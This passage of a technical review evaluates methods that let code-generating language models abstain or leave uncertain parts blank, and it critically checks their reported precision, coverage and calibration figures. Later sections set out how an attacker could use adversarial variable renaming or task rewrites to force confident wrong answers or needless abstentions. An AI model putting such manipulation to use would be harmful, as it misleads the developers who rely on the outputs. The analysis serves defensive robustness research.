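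The main results are precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) and F1, which combines precision with the share of unsolvable tasks that the system caught. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B on HumanEval's 164 problems, CodeRefuser scored 72.0% on precision and 69.9% on F1. The token-probability rule scored 36.4% and 53.4%, which is what a system would get by abstaining on every task if 36.4% of them were unsolvable. Together, these figures imply that CodeRefuser abstained on roughly a third of the tasks and should have refused about 18% of those it accepted.

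The HumanEval results are noisy because only about 66 problems were left for testing. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a precision of 73.3% corresponds to about seven abstentions per run. When the researchers set the thresholds on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, its precision fell to 40.6%. They conclude that CodeRefuser transfers well between datasets, which is fair for the other three models but not for Qwen2.5-Coder.

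### When a model repeats its own mistake

Agreement between programs is only useful if wrong programs tend to disagree, but *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong programs often make the same mistake. Two small models each wrote six programs per problem for a set of easy contest problems. Among the problems where at least three of a model's programs were wrong, at least five of the six made the same mistake on 49% for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. CodeRefuser would accept in these cases because the matching programs form a large group.

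Different models tend to make different mistakes. With three programs from each model, the share of such problems fell to 6%. Wei and colleagues therefore pool the programs of two models and compute the entropy of the groups. For $L$ models with equal weight, this equals

$$H_{\text{ensemble}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}H_j+D,$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy for model $j$ alone and $D$ measures how much the models' groups differ. Suppose each model writes six identical programs, but the two models' programs behave differently. Each model's own entropy is 0, while the pooled entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

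The researchers then chose thresholds that would accept only 5% of wrong programs. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, using two models instead of one raised the share of correct programs accepted from 18.0% to 48.9%. With thresholds that would accept 10% of wrong programs, the share rose from 36.0% to 77.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's headline gain of about 53%, which is in overall accuracy. A system that accepts 77.4% of correct programs and rejects 90% of wrong ones must be right between 77.4% and 90% of the time, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 62.6%. The two results probably come from different thresholds.

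A second experiment measures coverage directly. A pair of small models answers a problem if their programs agree and enough of them pass the public tests. Otherwise, the pair sends the problem to a larger model.

| First stage | Coverage | Accuracy on answered problems | Wrong answers, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.9% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Two models | 69.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
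| Two models, lower threshold | 81.0% | 81.8% | 14.7% |

The pair makes about half as many mistakes as the single model, but it also answers less often. If we interpolate between the last two rows, the pair would be wrong on about 11% of problems at the single model's coverage, which is no improvement. The comparison is rough, partly because the pair's second model is weaker and may make the answers worse. Still, it suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from abstaining more.

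Ensembles like this pair should be harder to trick into a wrong answer than Bielik and Vechev's chain, but easier to make abstain. An attacker can make the pair abstain by changing the behaviour of one model's programs, but a wrong answer requires both models to make the same mistake. In the chain, the attacker has to make every model abstain to prevent an answer, but needs only one confident mistake to produce a wrong one.

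### A framework that is mostly a plan

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes a single framework for models that classify code and models that write it. The model estimates how likely it is to be right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model abstains and passes the input to other tools, such as a static analyser.

Their experiments cover only the first part and a simple form of the second. They tried 16 uncertainty scores on defect prediction, vulnerability detection and code generation, and none worked reliably on all three. They also tested two ways to turn a model's raw scores into better probabilities. For code written by DeepSeek-Coder-7B, recalibration lowered the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, from 0.273 to 0.162. For defect prediction with the same model, a small predictor trained on the raw outputs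 lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.098. At 80% coverage, accuracy was over 70% for generation and over 90% for defect prediction.

Those accuracies are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the accuracy at full coverage. The recalibration for generated code can't have improved them, because it applies an increasing function to the confidence scores. Their order stays the same, so the model answers the same 80% of inputs as before.

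The rest is proposed work that Rathnasuriya and Yang planned to complete within a year. It includes training a classifier with an extra "reject" class (the same idea as the type predictor's tenth label), rewarding a generator for caution, measuring how much predictions vary under small disturbances, and building all the tools for handling abstentions. The list of contributions includes a demonstration of how to train models to abstain, but the paper contains no such experiment.

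### Leaving holes in a program

A model that is unsure of one argument can leave out that argument and still return the rest of the program. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) replace the uncertain parts of a program with holes, written `??`. The partial program represents every program that can be made by filling the holes.

The method starts from the model's most probable program and its syntax tree. Each node in the tree has a score of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A solver removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total score of the remaining nodes below a limit $\tau$. It can make only a few holes, and each must be a complete branch so that brackets always match.

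Suppose a model writes `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` and gives the call a probability of 0.9, the first argument 0.8 and `radix` 0.2. Their negative log probabilities are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61. With a limit of 0.5, the solver removes `radix` and returns `parseInt(hex.substring(1), ??)`.

To set $\tau$, Khakhar and colleagues count how often the correct program is missing from the set on calibration examples. Suppose the user wants 99% confidence that the set misses the correct program at most 15% of the time. With 100 calibration examples, the method then allows at most 6 misses, because if the true rate were 15%, 7 or fewer misses would happen by chance more than 1% of the time.

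At that 15% tolerance, the system removed about 45% of the nodes from database queries and 55% from Python programs. That is a lot to remove, because Codex, which wrote the Python code, was already right about 74% of the time without any holes. The system deleted more than half the code to raise that to at least 85%. As with abstention, the guarantee can also be met trivially, since a program that consists of a single hole always satisfies it.

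In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of deleted code in two ways. The 2023 method compares each partial program with one reference solution, so it counts a correct program written differently as a miss. Xu and colleagues sample 20 more programs for each calibration task and accept any that pass the tests. They also drop the rule that code removed at one limit must stay removed at every stricter one. Under that rule, a system allowed only one hole can't switch from removing the first argument to removing the second, so it has to delete the whole call.

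With these changes and Learn Then Test, their system removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. In one experiment on MBPP, however, it still deleted 71.8% of the nodes, and 88.5% of the resulting partial programs had a correct completion. If no limit passes the statistical test, the system abstains entirely.

A milder option than withholding code is to show it and mark the doubtful lines. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that each line is correct or will need editing. If the estimate is wrong, a programmer still has all the code, but an automated tool would still need a rule for which lines to trust.

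### Why calibration fails against an attacker

The guarantees for CodeRefuser and for programs with holes assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. An attacker who picks the worst rewrite of each task breaks this assumption. If $R(x)$ is the risk on task $x$, calibration bounds the first of these quantities, while the attacker determines the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}R(x+\delta)\Big].$$

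A model's error rate can be much higher under attack than in calibration. Suppose each rewrite of a task has a 1% chance of producing a confident mistake, independently of the others. Calibration on ordinary or randomly rewritten tasks would correctly give an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who can try 300 rewrites of each task would find a mistake on about 95% of tasks.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that invisible changes to images can drastically reduce how often the set contains the correct label. Robust versions of the method compute the highest score each label could have had before the attack and include the label if that score passes the threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make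 Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains the standard argument that any label in the set for the original input then stays in the set for the altered one.

The same idea would work for renaming, since the original program is always among the renamings of the altered one. But the label sets would grow, because a label is included if it scores high under just one renaming. A type predictor that answers only when the set contains a single type would then abstain more often.

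Another option is to calibrate on attacked inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) finds that a suitable attack during calibration keeps the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label close to its target over a range of attack strengths. Learn Then Test could do this for CodeRefuser if each task's risk were replaced by the highest risk found in a search over its rewrites. The bound would then hold for attackers who use the same search, but not for attackers with a better one. Calibration would also take a lot of compute, since with Bielik and Vechev's limit of 1,300 rewrites, the model would have to write 83,200 programs per task.

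Neither option has been tried with the code systems described here. CodeRefuser, the ensemble, the answer-or-defer framework and both systems that leave holes were neither trained on rewritten inputs nor reported to have been tested on them. The closest test is CodeRefuser's switch from MBPP to HumanEval, which changes the tasks but involves no attacker. Rathnasuriya and Yang plan "robustness testing", but they mean testing on models whose internals they can't access.

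### What renaming does to answers and confidence

Shen and colleagues measured how renaming affects code completion, a task close to CodeRefuser's. They gave models the start of a HumanEval solution without the problem description, and replaced its names with names from an unrelated program. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success rate fell from 86.2% to 57.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 88.2% to 73.2%. Neutral names such as `var0` did little harm, and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rate to 89.4%.

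DeepSeek-Coder-V2 could answer at most 57.5/86.2, or 67%, of the tasks after the misleading renaming if it were to keep its original accuracy of 86.2%. Reaching this limit would require a confidence score that picked out every correct program. With a realistic score, coverage would be lower, or more of the answers would be wrong. The same calculation gives a limit of 83% for GPT-4o-mini.

Type prediction held up much better. For 317 Python variables, the researchers replaced the variable's name with a placeholder or with a name that suggested a different type:

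| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No change from the original was statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers selected variables whose types the nearby code determines, which excludes cases like `radix`, where abstention matters most. They also changed only one variable in each program and tried one name of each kind, whereas a robustness test would search for the name most likely to cause an error. Such searches do find failures, as in an example from *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, where renaming `config` to `__tmp0` makes a model predict a nonexistent type, `Repository`, for a dictionary.

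A system that abstains also depends on how the model's confidence changes. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small language models to predict the output of short programs. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names.

Le and colleagues found that, compared with meaningless names, misleading names lowered the models' confidence in their wrong answers on 26 of 50 tasks and raised it on 24. A confidence threshold therefore may not turn most of the new mistakes into abstentions. In programs where the new names were especially misleading and the models' uncertainty was concentrated on them, 10% of answers were both wrong and unusually confident, compared with 5% where both effects were weak. The 10% figure comes from only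 80 answers, so the difference could be chance.

These results can't be converted into coverage because Le and colleagues rescaled confidence within each model and condition. If "condition" includes the kind of renaming, the rescaling would hide a drop in confidence that affected all programs equally, even though such a drop would make a model with a fixed threshold abstain more. A simple experiment would show how renaming affects coverage by fixing the threshold on the original programs, renaming the variables, and counting how many answers remain.
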